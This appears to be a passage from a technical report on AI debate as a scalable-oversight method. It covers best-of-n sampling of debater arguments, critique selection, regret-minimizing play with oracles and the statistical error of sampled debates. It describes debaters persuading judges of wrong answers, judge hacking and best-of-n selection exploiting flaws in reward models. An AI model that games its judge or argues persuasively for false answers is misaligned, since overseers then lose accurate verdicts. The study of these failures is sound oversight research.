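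An argument scored against a placeholder faces almost no opposition. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the debater's answer gets a probability of 99.98% with the better of two candidate arguments and 95.4% with the worse one. Both would easily beat a silent opponent, so the choice between them depends on a small difference near the top of the scale.

Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement, in which a critic model that can read the story writes several comments on a debater's argument. A scoring model ranks the comments by how helpful they are, and the debater revises its argument using the best one. This critic only helps the debater and never addresses the judge. The procedure doesn't check that the revised argument is more persuasive than the original, unless the experimenter also samples several revisions and selects among them. Four arguments, eight comments and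 four revisions take 16 model calls, the same as best-of-16. With the same number of calls, plain best-of-n produced more persuasive debaters. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder for a model than recognising a good argument.

Revision also sometimes led a debater defending the wrong answer to concede, because the critic asked for evidence that the story did not contain. Concessions raise judge accuracy but are not evidence about debate itself, since the judge only has to notice that one side has given up. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their prompts for persuasiveness on both sides rather than for judge accuracy.

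### Why the placeholder can pick the wrong argument

Suppose a debater has two possible opening arguments. The bold one relies on a striking quotation whose meaning changes when the opponent quotes the next sentence of the story. The careful one relies on a duller quotation that still supports the argument in context. The table gives the judge's probability that the debater's answer is right.

| Opening argument | Against the placeholder | After the opponent's best reply |
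|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Against the placeholder, the bold argument scores 0.95 and the careful one scores 0.80, so the bold one is selected. Its score falls to 0.30 after the opponent's reply, while the careful argument would still score 0.65. A debater who took the reply into account would therefore pick the careful argument.

More samples make this worse. If half of the model's arguments are bold, a debater who submits its first sample has an expected score of 0.475 after the best reply. With four samples, there is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one is bold, and the debater will submit a bold one because it scores higher against the placeholder. The expected score after the best reply then drops to 0.32. The score against the placeholder rises from 0.875 to 0.94, so an experimenter who looked only at that score would think the debater had improved.

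Real opposing arguments help, but they may not be enough if nobody has selected them. Suppose one opposing argument in five exposes the quotation, and the other four do no more damage than the placeholder. The bold argument then averages 0.82 and the careful one 0.77, so a debater that ranks its arguments by average score still chooses the bold one. If the opponent draws five opposing arguments and keeps the best, the one it keeps exposes the quotation about two thirds of the time, and the expected scores fall to 0.51 for the bold argument and 0.70 for the careful one. The experimenter therefore has to let the opponent select as well to find out which argument is stronger against a strong opponent.

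A placeholder would still rank arguments correctly if good replies lowered all their scores by similar amounts, and the evidence suggests that it often ranks them well enough. Radhakrishnan and Khan et al. both tested their selected debaters against real opponents, who could also attack earlier arguments in the three-round debates. Debaters with larger N generally won more often. So the arguments selected using the placeholder were usually better than unselected ones, although this doesn't show that they were the best available replies to a strong opponent.

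### Letting the debater choose

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared sampled arguments with one another instead of with a placeholder. Their debater, Gemini Pro 1.5, wrote four arguments, and the same model then picked the most persuasive. They chose this method partly because they did not have access to the debater's log probabilities. They also thought it was more principled to compare the arguments directly, and they expected the debater model to judge arguments better than the weaker models that would judge the debate.

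The drawback is that the selecting model has to predict what will persuade the judge. If a weak judge rewards long quotations but the debater model selects for tight reasoning, the judge's score may not rise at all. This could protect the debate from judge hacking. But a debater trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts would learn to use long quotations, so selection by the debater is a poor model of such training.

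Radhakrishnan also used no placeholder in the reinforcement learning part of his project. Claude 2 wrote an argument for each answer, and the judge read both. One side's reward was the difference between the judge's logits (the raw scores behind its token probabilities) for the two answers. The other side received the negative of this difference, so the rewards added up to zero. Each argument faced one from the current version of the same model, and over many games the debater learned what worked against itself.

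The sampling schemes and this training method compare as follows.

| Method | What scores a candidate | What the score leaves out | Nearest ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique selection, Saunders and colleagues | A rating of the critique's helpfulness | The judge's verdict on the answer, and any defence | A candid reviewer |
| Best-of-n, Radhakrishnan and Khan and colleagues | The judge's confidence, or that of a model standing in for it, against a placeholder | The opponent's argument in the same round and all later replies | The best case against a silent opponent |
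| Critique-and-refinement, Khan and colleagues | A rating of private advice to the debater | Whether the revision persuades the judge | A well-edited argument |
| Best of four, Kenton and colleagues | The debater model's opinion | The judge's own preferences | What the debater expects to persuade |
| Reinforcement learning, Radhakrishnan | The judge's preference between two real arguments | Replies, since each side writes once | A good response to a copy of oneself |

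### What stronger debaters did to judge accuracy

Khan and colleagues made the broadest comparison, a tournament of 20 debaters. GPT-4-Turbo played with N set to 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo played with N up to 16. Other entrants used critique-and-refinement with 2 or 16 comments, or combined eight comments with best-of-4. They converted the results into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Afterwards, each debater argued both sides of 400 new questions against a copy of itself, and GPT-4-Turbo judged.

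Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings. Each model also earned higher ratings when it argued for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo debaters at best-of-16, the judge reached 76% accuracy, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%.

Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, the single-expert set-up that Michael and colleagues had used. Without an opponent, greater persuasiveness lowered judge accuracy instead of raising it. As N increased, experts arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the right one, and at best-of-16 the model judge was only 54% accurate. Their explanation is that models trained to be honest already argue well for correct answers, so selection has more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones. In a debate,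 the same selection also strengthens the opponent who defends the truth.

This is good evidence that an opponent changes the effect of selecting for persuasiveness, but weaker evidence about the effect of N itself, because the choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness more than any sampling method did. The model also affects how well a debater reads the story and finds evidence. In ratings pooled over three model judges, GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 was 141 points above a single sample from Claude 2.1, which corresponds to winning about 69% of their debates. GPT-3.5-Turbo, also at best-of-16, was 60 points below that single sample. A line fitted to all 20 debaters therefore partly reflects differences between strong and weak models. Accuracy still rose with persuasiveness when the comparison was restricted to best-of-n with GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

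The gains from sampling levelled off after N = 16 for GPT-4-Turbo. For N = 32, Khan and colleagues had raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, from 0.8 to 1.0, and they suspect that this made the arguments too varied. The plateau might therefore come from the higher temperature rather than a limit of best-of-n. They also used GPT-4-Base instead to select the arguments, while GPT-4-Turbo still judged. Judge accuracy fell and tracked debater strength less closely. Selection helps the judge most when it uses the judge's own preferences, at least on these questions.

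Much of the benefit seems to come from the quotations. Debaters who used best-of-n or critique-and-refinement quoted more verified passages on average. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, judge accuracy dropped, and it was higher with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. So best-of-n may have helped the judge mainly by selecting arguments with better evidence. This benefit is smaller in tasks without a story to quote from.

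The selected debaters were also far from ideal. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had decided wrongly. In 67% of these, the debater with the correct answer used its evidence badly, often by overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. Choosing the best of 16 arguments does not help if none of them contains that passage. In 26% of the misjudged debates, that debater did not answer its opponent's arguments properly.

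Kenton and colleagues tested debate more widely in 2024, on nine tasks including mathematics, science and logic, and found a smaller effect. Reducing the number of samples from four to one did not substantially lower judge accuracy, although best-of-4 seemed to raise the debater's Elo rating. They called this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, because best-of-n is supposed to imitate training.

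The null result has at least two other explanations. The debater model chose the arguments, and the best of four is on average at the 80th percentile of the ranking used to select it. If the judge's preferences only partly matched the debater's, the chosen arguments would have been closer to average by the judge's standards. Kenton and colleagues conclude that their implementation of best-of-n did not help. The tasks also matter. Stronger debaters led to higher judge accuracy on tasks with a text to quote from, but on most other tasks the debaters differed less in both strength and effect on accuracy.

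In the same study, Kenton and colleagues came closer to a game in which the proposer picks its answer. They looked only at debates in which one side happened to defend the answer that the debater model itself believed, and at the matching consultancies. Judges caught the model's mistaken beliefs much more often in debate than in consultancy, but accepted its correct ones somewhat less often. Because the answers were chosen by the model's belief rather than the judge's score, the experiment can't show whether selection by the judge would lead to more correct answers.

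Radhakrishnan found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n both raised the debaters' ratings and that the two gains were additive. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. However, he trained the judge on the correct answers alongside the debaters, so these figures compare successive versions of the judge, and each figure averages over debaters of different strengths. The improvement therefore shows that the judge learned to read debates better. The judge had not just learned to guess the answers without the arguments, since a judge that could not see them stayed at about 67% on new questions even after training on the same answers. When Radhakrishnan compared weaker and stronger debaters directly, he found no strong effect on accuracy, and he suspected that the models were not yet capable enough.

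*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al.) counts this project among the attempts that failed to show a significant gain from training debaters, and presents its own result as the first to show one.

### Repeated play with a best-response oracle

The schemes above improve an argument only once. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how two players could approach ideal play by playing the same game many times. The players move simultaneously, so ideal play may require randomness, unlike in the proposer-critic game.

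External regret measures a player's progress over T rounds. It is the most the player could have earned by submitting the same text every round, minus what it actually earned. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. When both players in a zero-sum game achieve this, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

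The usual algorithms for keeping regret low store a weight for every possible move and update all the weights after each round. With N possible texts, that means N updates per round, which is impossible when N is around $10^{470}$, as it is for texts of 100 tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore assume a best-response oracle. This is a procedure that takes everything the opponent has played so far and returns the text that would have scored highest against it:

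$$\arg\max_i \sum_{s=1}^{t} A(i,j_s).$$

Here $A(i,j_s)$ is the player's reward for text $i$ against the opponent's text $j_s$ from round $s$. The theory counts each call to the oracle as one step of computation, however many texts there are. A strong language model could serve as a rough oracle, for example by drawing n arguments and keeping the one that does best against the opponent's past arguments. A placeholder would not work because it discards the history the oracle must respond to.

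Always playing the oracle's choice can fail even with two possible moves. Take the earlier example in which the proposer's two answers have different flaws, the critic has room to name only one, and both write at the same time. Suppose the critic always names the flaw that would have been right most often so far. A proposer can exploit this rule by always giving the answer with the other flaw. The critic then scores 0 over T rounds, although it could have scored at least T/2 by naming the more common flaw every time. Its regret is therefore at least T/2, which grows linearly with the number of rounds.

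Randomness fixes this small example, but an exact oracle does not provide the right kind of randomness in a large game. It returns only the winner, so the player doesn't learn which other texts came close or how often to play them. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Hazan and Koren that, without further structure in the game, no algorithm with an exact oracle and a running time polynomial in log N can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{N}$. For texts of 100 tokens, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{235}$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds can never exceed T, and a guarantee of that size is useless for any feasible number of rounds.

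The remedy is to add random noise inside the search. A smooth oracle adds a random number $r_i$ to the total score of each text before picking the highest:

$$\arg\max_i \left(\sum_{s=1}^{t} A(i,j_s)+r_i\right).$$

Kalai and Vempala's Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader algorithm plays whatever this oracle returns. The noise makes the choice hard for an opponent to predict. It also makes the choice more stable, because the leading text is usually ahead by more than one round's score can overturn.

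How much noise to add is a tradeoff. If the random numbers follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$, the largest of N such numbers is about $(\ln N)/\eta$, which limits how far the noise can lead the player away from the best text. In each round, the chance that a new score changes the leader is of the order of $\eta$, which adds about $\eta T$ to the regret over T rounds. The total,

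$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\eta T,$$

is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, where both terms equal $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. The expected regret is therefore of the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

The logarithm greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. For texts of 100 tokens, $\ln N$ is about 1,080. If we ignore the constant factor, the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after about 108,000 rounds. That is a lot of debates about one question, but a training run could contain that many games.

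Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm that keeps internal regret low at the same time. Internal regret measures how much a player would have gained by switching to a particular other move every time it played a given one. This matters in games where the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Chen and colleagues say that low external regret is enough for zero-sum debate.

The theory relies on a smooth oracle, which has to find the exact best text among all N, with a separate random number attached to each. No language model can do that, and the regret bound does not cover an oracle that misses most of the good texts, as a sampler would.

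### Debates with noisy feedback

Chen and colleagues tried a loose version of the idea in debates on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo played both debaters and the judge, and only the debaters could read the passage. The debates lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge either voted or asked for more. It also commented on the arguments and gave a probability for each answer, which the debaters saw before writing again.

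In the control condition, the models always chose the most likely next word and the debaters saw the judge's true probabilities. Chen and colleagues compared this with three versions that added randomness. In the first, they added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities that each debater saw. In the second, they let the debaters pick their words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.8. The third version combined both changes.

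All three versions produced a higher share of correct verdicts than the control, and the combination did best. Only the combination's improvement was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045 on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, and correcting for testing three versions would require a p-value below 0.017. The judge also abstained less often in the combined version, so some of the extra correct verdicts may come from debates where it would otherwise have abstained.

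These debates also differ from the algorithm, which adds noise to the total score of every possible text and then finds the best one. In the experiment, a debater saw one slightly wrong probability and wrote its next argument without searching over alternatives. Sampling words may simply have produced more varied arguments than always choosing the most likely one. Chen and colleagues call the experiments a proof of concept and consider the results consistent with their theory, but with 100 questions and no search for best responses, the debates provide little evidence that perturbation brought the players closer to equilibrium.

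## How far sampled play falls from ideal play

An exact best-response oracle searches every possible text, but a pool of 50 critiques covers almost none of them. Some of the errors that result from sampling make answers look better than they would under ideal play, some make them look worse, and some only add noise. The probability formulas below are standard statistics, and the worked examples that apply them to debate are calculations, not experimental results, unless a source is named.

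### Critiques the sample misses

Call a critique decisive if it brings the judge's score for an answer down to about the lowest level that any critique could reach. Suppose the critic model has probability $e$ of writing a decisive critique each time it tries. Then m independent critiques include no decisive one with probability

$$(1-e)^m.$$

| Probability $e$ of a decisive critique | All 10 critiques miss | All 50 critiques miss | Critiques needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
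|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

By the same formula, an unsuccessful search for a decisive critique proves little. If none of 50 critiques of an answer is decisive, an experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that $e$ is below 5.8%.

Missed critiques make answers look too good. If an answer scores $h$ after an ordinary critique and $l$ after a decisive one, its expected value against a critic with m fresh samples is

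$$l+(h-l)(1-e)^m.$$

Under ideal play the value would be $l$, so the error is $(h-l)(1-e)^m$, which is never negative. The error is largest for answers whose flaws the critic rarely finds. Suppose two wrong answers both score 0.8 after an ordinary critique and 0.1 after a decisive one. Both have a value of 0.1 under ideal play. At $m$ = 10, the expected value is 0.34 for the answer with $e$ = 10% and 0.73 for the answer with $e$ = 1%. A proposer that picks the answer with the higher expected value therefore picks the one whose flaw the critic is less likely to find.

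A right answer that scores 0.7 against every critique would lose to the answer with that hidden flaw at m = 10, but would win from m = 16 onwards. Sixteen critiques still miss the flaw 85% of the time, but they find it often enough to bring the flawed answer's average score below 0.7. With $e$ = 0.1%, the right answer would need 155 critiques to win.

These values are averages over many pools, but an experimenter has only one. With $e$ = 1%, 61% of pools of 50 contain no decisive critique. In those pools the wrong answer stays at 0.8 however large $m$ becomes, because increasing $m$ only makes the critic choose more strictly among the critiques it already has. Only a larger pool can add new ones.

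A false critique can still convince the judge that an answer is wrong. When the critic misses convincing critiques, right answers as well as wrong ones can therefore look better than they would under ideal play. The proposer's accuracy falls only if wrong answers benefit more. On one of the programming problems that Arcadia Alignment examined, even the best-of-10 critic could not produce a working counterexample to a wrong program.

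A small sample is not enough to estimate $e$, but work on harmful outputs shows how small such probabilities can be. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. One of the Llama models also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 samples per request. A ranking of answers by their worst sampled critique could also reverse as the number of samples grows.

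### Missed answers pull in the opposite direction

The proposer can also miss good answers. If a share $g$ of the model's answers would hold up under ideal criticism, $n$ draws include none of them with probability $(1-g)^n$. This makes the sampled game look worse for the proposer than the ideal game, because the best of the $n$ sampled answers can't be better than the best answer the model could have written.

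This was probably a minor problem in Arcadia Alignment's main experiments. The group kept only questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. If each answer has a one-in-eight chance of being correct, a pool of 50 contains no correct answer only 0.1% of the time, though a proposer drawing ten answers would get no correct one 26% of the time.

Together, the two errors can make the same sample sizes underestimate or overestimate the ideal value. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are right and score 0.6 after any critique. The others are wrong and, as before, score 0.8 after an ordinary critique and 0.1 after a decisive one. The ideal value of this game is 0.6. With a proposer at n = 1 and a critic at m = 10, the expected score is 0.37 if each sampled critique of a wrong answer has a 10% chance of being decisive, and 0.72 if it has a 1% chance.

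Letting the proposer choose from more samples helps only when the flaws are easy to find. At n = 10 in the easy case, a proposer that knows these expected values chooses a right answer whenever it has drawn at least one, which happens 65% of the time. In the hard case it nearly always chooses a wrong answer, because wrong answers have an expected value of 0.73 and right answers only 0.6.

Selection also inflates the winner's score when the values are noisy, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten answers are equally good, and the judge's scores for each have a standard deviation of 0.2 across critiques. Averaging over 50 critiques gives a standard error of 0.028, so the highest of the ten averages exceeds the true value by about 1.54 standard errors, or 0.04, on average. With one critique per answer, the excess would be 0.31.

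The winner's curse inflates the win rate but not the proposer accuracy, because the correctness labels are not used to choose the answer. Noise usually lowers accuracy by making the ranking less informative. An experimenter could remove the inflation by ranking the answers on half of their critiques and calculating the win rate from the other half.

### When more answers make the choice worse

Several works of 2025 study the same trade-off for a single player. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) consider a model that writes N answers and submits the one with the highest score from an imperfect reward model. They compare its true reward with that of a better way of answering. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is large enough, the shortfall is at most of the order of

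$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, over answers the model normally writes. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rarely the model writes the answers we want. If the better way of answering is to give only the model's own correct answers, and a share $g$ of its answers are correct, then $C = 1/g$.

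The first term is the loss from missed answers, which shrinks as $N$ grows. Huang and colleagues replace it with a term of order $e^{-N/C}$ under a stricter condition, which limits how rare any single desired answer can be. Here $C$ is that condition's coefficient. When $C = 1/g$, the new term is nearly the same as the miss probability $(1-g)^N$.

The second term is the loss from selecting on a flawed score, and it grows with N. Suppose the reward model is almost perfect but gives its highest score to a rare kind of wrong answer that makes up 2% of the samples. With 50 samples, best-of-n picks such an answer 64% of the time. These mistakes are rare enough that the reward model's average error is small, but best-of-n selects for them.

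Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that the shortfall grows with the square root of N for some models and reward models. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

In debate, the value $V_m(a)$ replaces the reward model's score, so $\varepsilon$ depends on the critic. A wrong answer whose flaw the critic finds only once in a thousand attempts is a rare but large error, and a proposer with a large n is likely to find such an answer. But the theorem does not cover the critic's selection, and its constants are too loose for a numerical forecast. If the values typically differ from the truth by 0.4, the second term exceeds 1 at n = 10.

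The same work proposes a method that doesn't deteriorate as N grows. It weights each answer by how far its score exceeds a threshold, so a single very high score can't determine the choice. This is useful for getting good answers from an unreliable judge, but less suitable for imitating ideal play, because the ideal proposer always picks the answer with the highest score.

### A pool of fifty that behaves like a pool of ten

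Even if the sampled texts represent the model fairly, a strong player uses only a few of them. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 50 equal weights it is 50. Under best-of-n, an item at relative height $u=r/N$ in the ranking has a weight of about $nu^{n-1}/N$, which gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N(2n-1)}{n^2}.$$

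With N = 50 answers, the effective number of answers is 37.5 at n = 2, 9.5 at n = 10 and 4.9 at n = 20. To get an effective number of 50 at n = 10, an experimenter would need about 263 answers.

If every answer near the top of the ranking has an even chance of being correct, these numbers give a standard error in proposer accuracy on one question of 7 percentage points at n = 1, 16 at n = 10 and 23 at n = 20. Averaging over ten questions reduces the errors at n = 10 and n = 20 to 5 and 7 points. Arcadia Alignment therefore drew pools of 50 but reported its main comparisons at Bo(10), and warned that its estimates become less certain as n grows.

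The concentration compounds with each turn. With n = m = 10, the result depends mainly on about 90 of the 2,500 answer-critique pairs. If the rebutting player also plays best of ten from a pool of 20 replies, the effective number of replies per critique is 3.8, and the result depends mainly on about 340 of the 50,000 exchanges.

An answer's value is especially unstable when decisive critiques are rare, which makes a strong critic hardest to measure in the cases where it should help most. In the earlier example with $e$ = 1%, a pool of 50 critiques usually contains at most one decisive critique. At m = 1, a single decisive critique gets 2% of the weight, so the answer's value varies between pools with a standard deviation of only 0.01. At m = 10, it gets 18% of the weight, so the standard deviation rises to 0.08.

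### Drawing with or without replacement

Arcadia Alignment's formula is based on draws with replacement, so some draws are repeats. Ten draws from a pool of 50 contain 9.1 different answers on average, and twenty contain 16.6. A proposer labelled Bo(20) is therefore closer to one that writes 17 fresh answers than to one that writes 20.

In the estimator that Gao and colleagues used, all n items are different, and an item of rank r wins with probability

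$$\binom{r-1}{n-1}\bigg/\binom{N}{n},$$

which at n = 20 is 0.40 for the best of 50 items, compared with 0.33 with replacement. The gap is much smaller at n = 10. The estimator without replacement is unbiased: averaged over many pools, it gives the same result as a game in which the player writes n fresh texts. The estimator with replacement makes both players look slightly weaker than they would be with fresh texts. For instance, if $e$ = 1%, a critic that writes ten fresh critiques finds a decisive one 9.6% of the time. One that draws ten times from a pool of 50, with replacement, does so 8.8% of the time.

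Drawing without replacement removes this bias but slightly reduces precision. At n = 10, the effective number of answers is 8.6 without replacement and 9.5 with it. Drawing without replacement also can't correct the ranking of the answers, which still relies on 50 sampled critiques of each. The result is therefore unbiased for a proposer that ranks its answers using those critiques, rather than for one that knows their true values.

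### Error bars from a nested bootstrap

Arcadia Alignment used the bootstrap to find out how much of a result is due to luck in sampling. This standard method treats the data as the whole population, draws new data sets from them with replacement, and repeats the calculation on each. If the results vary a lot between these data sets, they would also vary a lot if the experiment were repeated.

The bootstrap resamples debates at three levels, drawing questions with replacement, then answers to each question, then critiques of each answer. After each round, the experimenter ranks everything again and recalculates proposer accuracy. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these accuracies. A resample of 50 critiques omits the most damaging one 36% of the time, so the interval reflects how heavily the result depends on that critique.

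Arcadia Alignment also used paired samples to compare a critic at Bo(m) with one at Bo(1), calculating the difference between their accuracies on the same resampled data. Suppose each accuracy has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 7.1 points. If hard questions lower both accuracies and give the errors a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is only 3.2 points. Even with pairing, the intervals were too wide to tell whether a small benefit from critic selection was real.

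The intervals may be somewhat wider than necessary because the bootstrap resamples answers and critiques as well as questions. For a plain average, resampling only the questions would capture the noise within each question, since each question's result contains it. Resampling the answers and critiques too counts part of this noise twice. But with only ten questions, a bootstrap also tends to underestimate the variation between questions, which makes the intervals too narrow. It is hard to say which effect is larger for a ranked quantity like proposer accuracy.

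A more serious limitation is that the bootstrap can only redraw texts already in the pool. If none of the 50 critiques is decisive, no resample will contain a decisive one, and the interval around the answer's value may be very narrow but wrong. The bootstrap also works poorly for extremes, because about 64% of resamples have the same lowest score as the original pool. They therefore give only a rough estimate of how the minimum would vary across new pools. The intervals measure the noise in a sampled game but not its distance from ideal play.

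### Votes that make a critic look stronger

So far the judge's scores have been exact. If a score is the average of a few yes-or-no votes, the critic will sometimes select a critique because the votes happened to go against the answer, and the lowest score will be too low.

Suppose an answer's true score is 0.7 after every critique, so a critic gains nothing by choosing among them. With eight votes per critique, the lowest of ten measured scores is 0.44 on average, and the lowest of fifty is 0.32. An experimenter would see the answer's measured score fall sharply as the number of critiques, m, increases, and might conclude that the critic had found strong attacks. With 64 votes per critique, the lowest of ten would average about 0.61.

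This error can also change the order of the answers. Suppose answer A scores 0.6 after any of its 50 critiques, while answer B scores 0.55 after five of its critiques and 0.99 after the other 45. A critic that always picks the most damaging critique should leave A at 0.6 and B at 0.55, so A should win. But when each score is measured with eight votes, the lowest measured score averages 0.21 for A and 0.35 for B. B usually wins because only about five of its critiques are likely to get a low score by chance, compared with all 50 of A's.

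Voting noise affects Arcadia Alignment's test with a reasoning judge, but not its main experiments, which use token probabilities. A simple fix would be to score the selected critique with new votes and discard the ones that led to its selection. The new score would be unbiased, although the critic may still have picked the wrong critique.

Voting noise lowers an answer's sampled value, while missed critiques raise it. The sampled value can be close to the ideal one because these errors cancel. Adding votes without adding critiques could then move it further away.

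### Why sparse sampling does not remove the problem

In one well-known case, a tiny sample of an enormous tree is enough to choose a near-optimal action. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, studied a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses one of k actions, after which chance determines the next state. Their algorithm tries all k actions, draws C possible next states for each, and repeats this from every new state down to a depth of H. It estimates each action's value by averaging over the sampled states, then takes the best action.

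The number of samples C depends on the desired precision, the depth H and the number of actions k, but not on the number of states. The algorithm needs only the average outcome, which a small sample estimates well even when it covers the possible next states poorly. The total computation is on the order of $(kC)^H$, which still grows exponentially with depth.

The sparse-sampling result depends on trying every action. In debate, the actions are the possible texts, and there are too many to try. Kearns and colleagues also note that their sparse tree is the same as the full tree when each action leads to only one next state. Adding a text to a debate has only one outcome, so there is nothing random to average over and their sampling method saves no computation.

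Their lower bound uses a tree in which every node has two branches and one random leaf holds a reward. Any algorithm that reliably plays close to optimally needs on the order of $2^H$ calls, because the rest of the tree gives no information about where the reward is. A decisive critique among harmless ones can be just as hard to find.

Part of the argument still holds, because the value of an answer against a critic with a fixed m is an average over the critic's random draws, which a sample can estimate however many texts are possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees that 185 critiques are enough to estimate the value at m = 1 to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Its extension to averages over groups of m samples requires 185 groups, or 1,850 critiques per answer at m = 10. These are worst-case figures, and 50 critiques will often give a smaller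 error than the bounds imply. But the figures are for players of limited strength, and the required number of critiques grows as m increases towards ideal play.

In longer debates, sampling can also miss rebuttals, which makes right answers look worse. Suppose a false critique would defeat a right answer unless the proposer gives a certain explanation, which the model writes 5% of the time. A pool of 20 rebuttals lacks that explanation 36% of the time, and the false critique then looks decisive. A missing move always hurts the player who would have made it, so the direction of the error alternates between turns. Kearns and colleagues can take fewer samples at each position deeper in the tree because they give later rewards less weight. That doesn't work for a debate, since the entire reward comes after the last turn.

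### What surviving a sample guarantees

Engineers face a related problem when a design has to work under more conditions than they can check. *The scenario approach to robust control design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) develops a method that samples the conditions at random and looks for the best design that meets all the sampled ones. The method's guarantee is about the share of all conditions that the design would violate.

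One version of the bound appears in *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024). For a design with d adjustable numbers, it is enough to sample

$$N\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+d\right)$$

conditions. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the resulting design then fails under at most a share $\epsilon$ of all conditions, weighted by how likely they are. If d = 10 and both $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are 5%, this takes 520 samples. Extra confidence is cheap, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ to one in a million raises the number to 953. The bound holds for any probability distribution over the conditions.

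In debate, the answer corresponds to the design, and the critiques correspond to the conditions it must satisfy. The bound doesn't apply directly because it assumes a convex problem, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and programs and proofs can't be blended this way. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the theory to choices without this structure. They calculate the guarantee after finding the solution, from the size of a subset of the samples that would have led to the same solution. But their samples all come from one common set of conditions, while a critic writes different critiques for different answers.

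For a finite pool of answers, a simpler argument gives a guarantee of the same kind. Say an answer survives a critique if its judge score stays above a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the proposer sees 50 independent critiques of each of 50 answers, then picks an answer that survived all of its critiques. An answer that fails each critique with probability $\epsilon$ survives all 50 with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{50}$. The chance that at least one such answer among the 50 survives is at most 50 times as large. Setting this bound to 5% gives $\epsilon$ = 12.9%, so the experimenter can be 95% confident that the chosen answer would fail at most 12.9% of new critiques from the same critic. This is higher than the 5.8% for an answer fixed in advance because the proposer picked a survivor from many candidates. Lowering it to 1% would take 688 critiques per answer.

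A bound on the share of successful critiques also limits a critic that draws several critiques. If at most 1% of new critiques would succeed, a critic with ten draws succeeds at most 9.6% of the time, and one with 100 draws at most 63% of the time. But ideal play allows the critic unlimited draws, and a critique with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as the model's most likely one. The bound therefore doesn't limit how damaging the worst critique can be. Training the critic by reinforcement learning could also make these rare critiques common, and a guarantee based on the old critic would then no longer hold.

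### Estimating what the sample missed

A stronger conclusion needs an assumption about the critiques that were never sampled. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assumed that extreme probabilities follow a regular pattern. They measured how likely each of a few hundred queries was to produce a harmful output, and forecast the highest probability among many thousands of further queries. To do this, they converted each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score in the tail. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

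For harmful chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the observed maximum 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues warn that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which queries are sampled, and that the sample may be too small to include any of the extreme tail.

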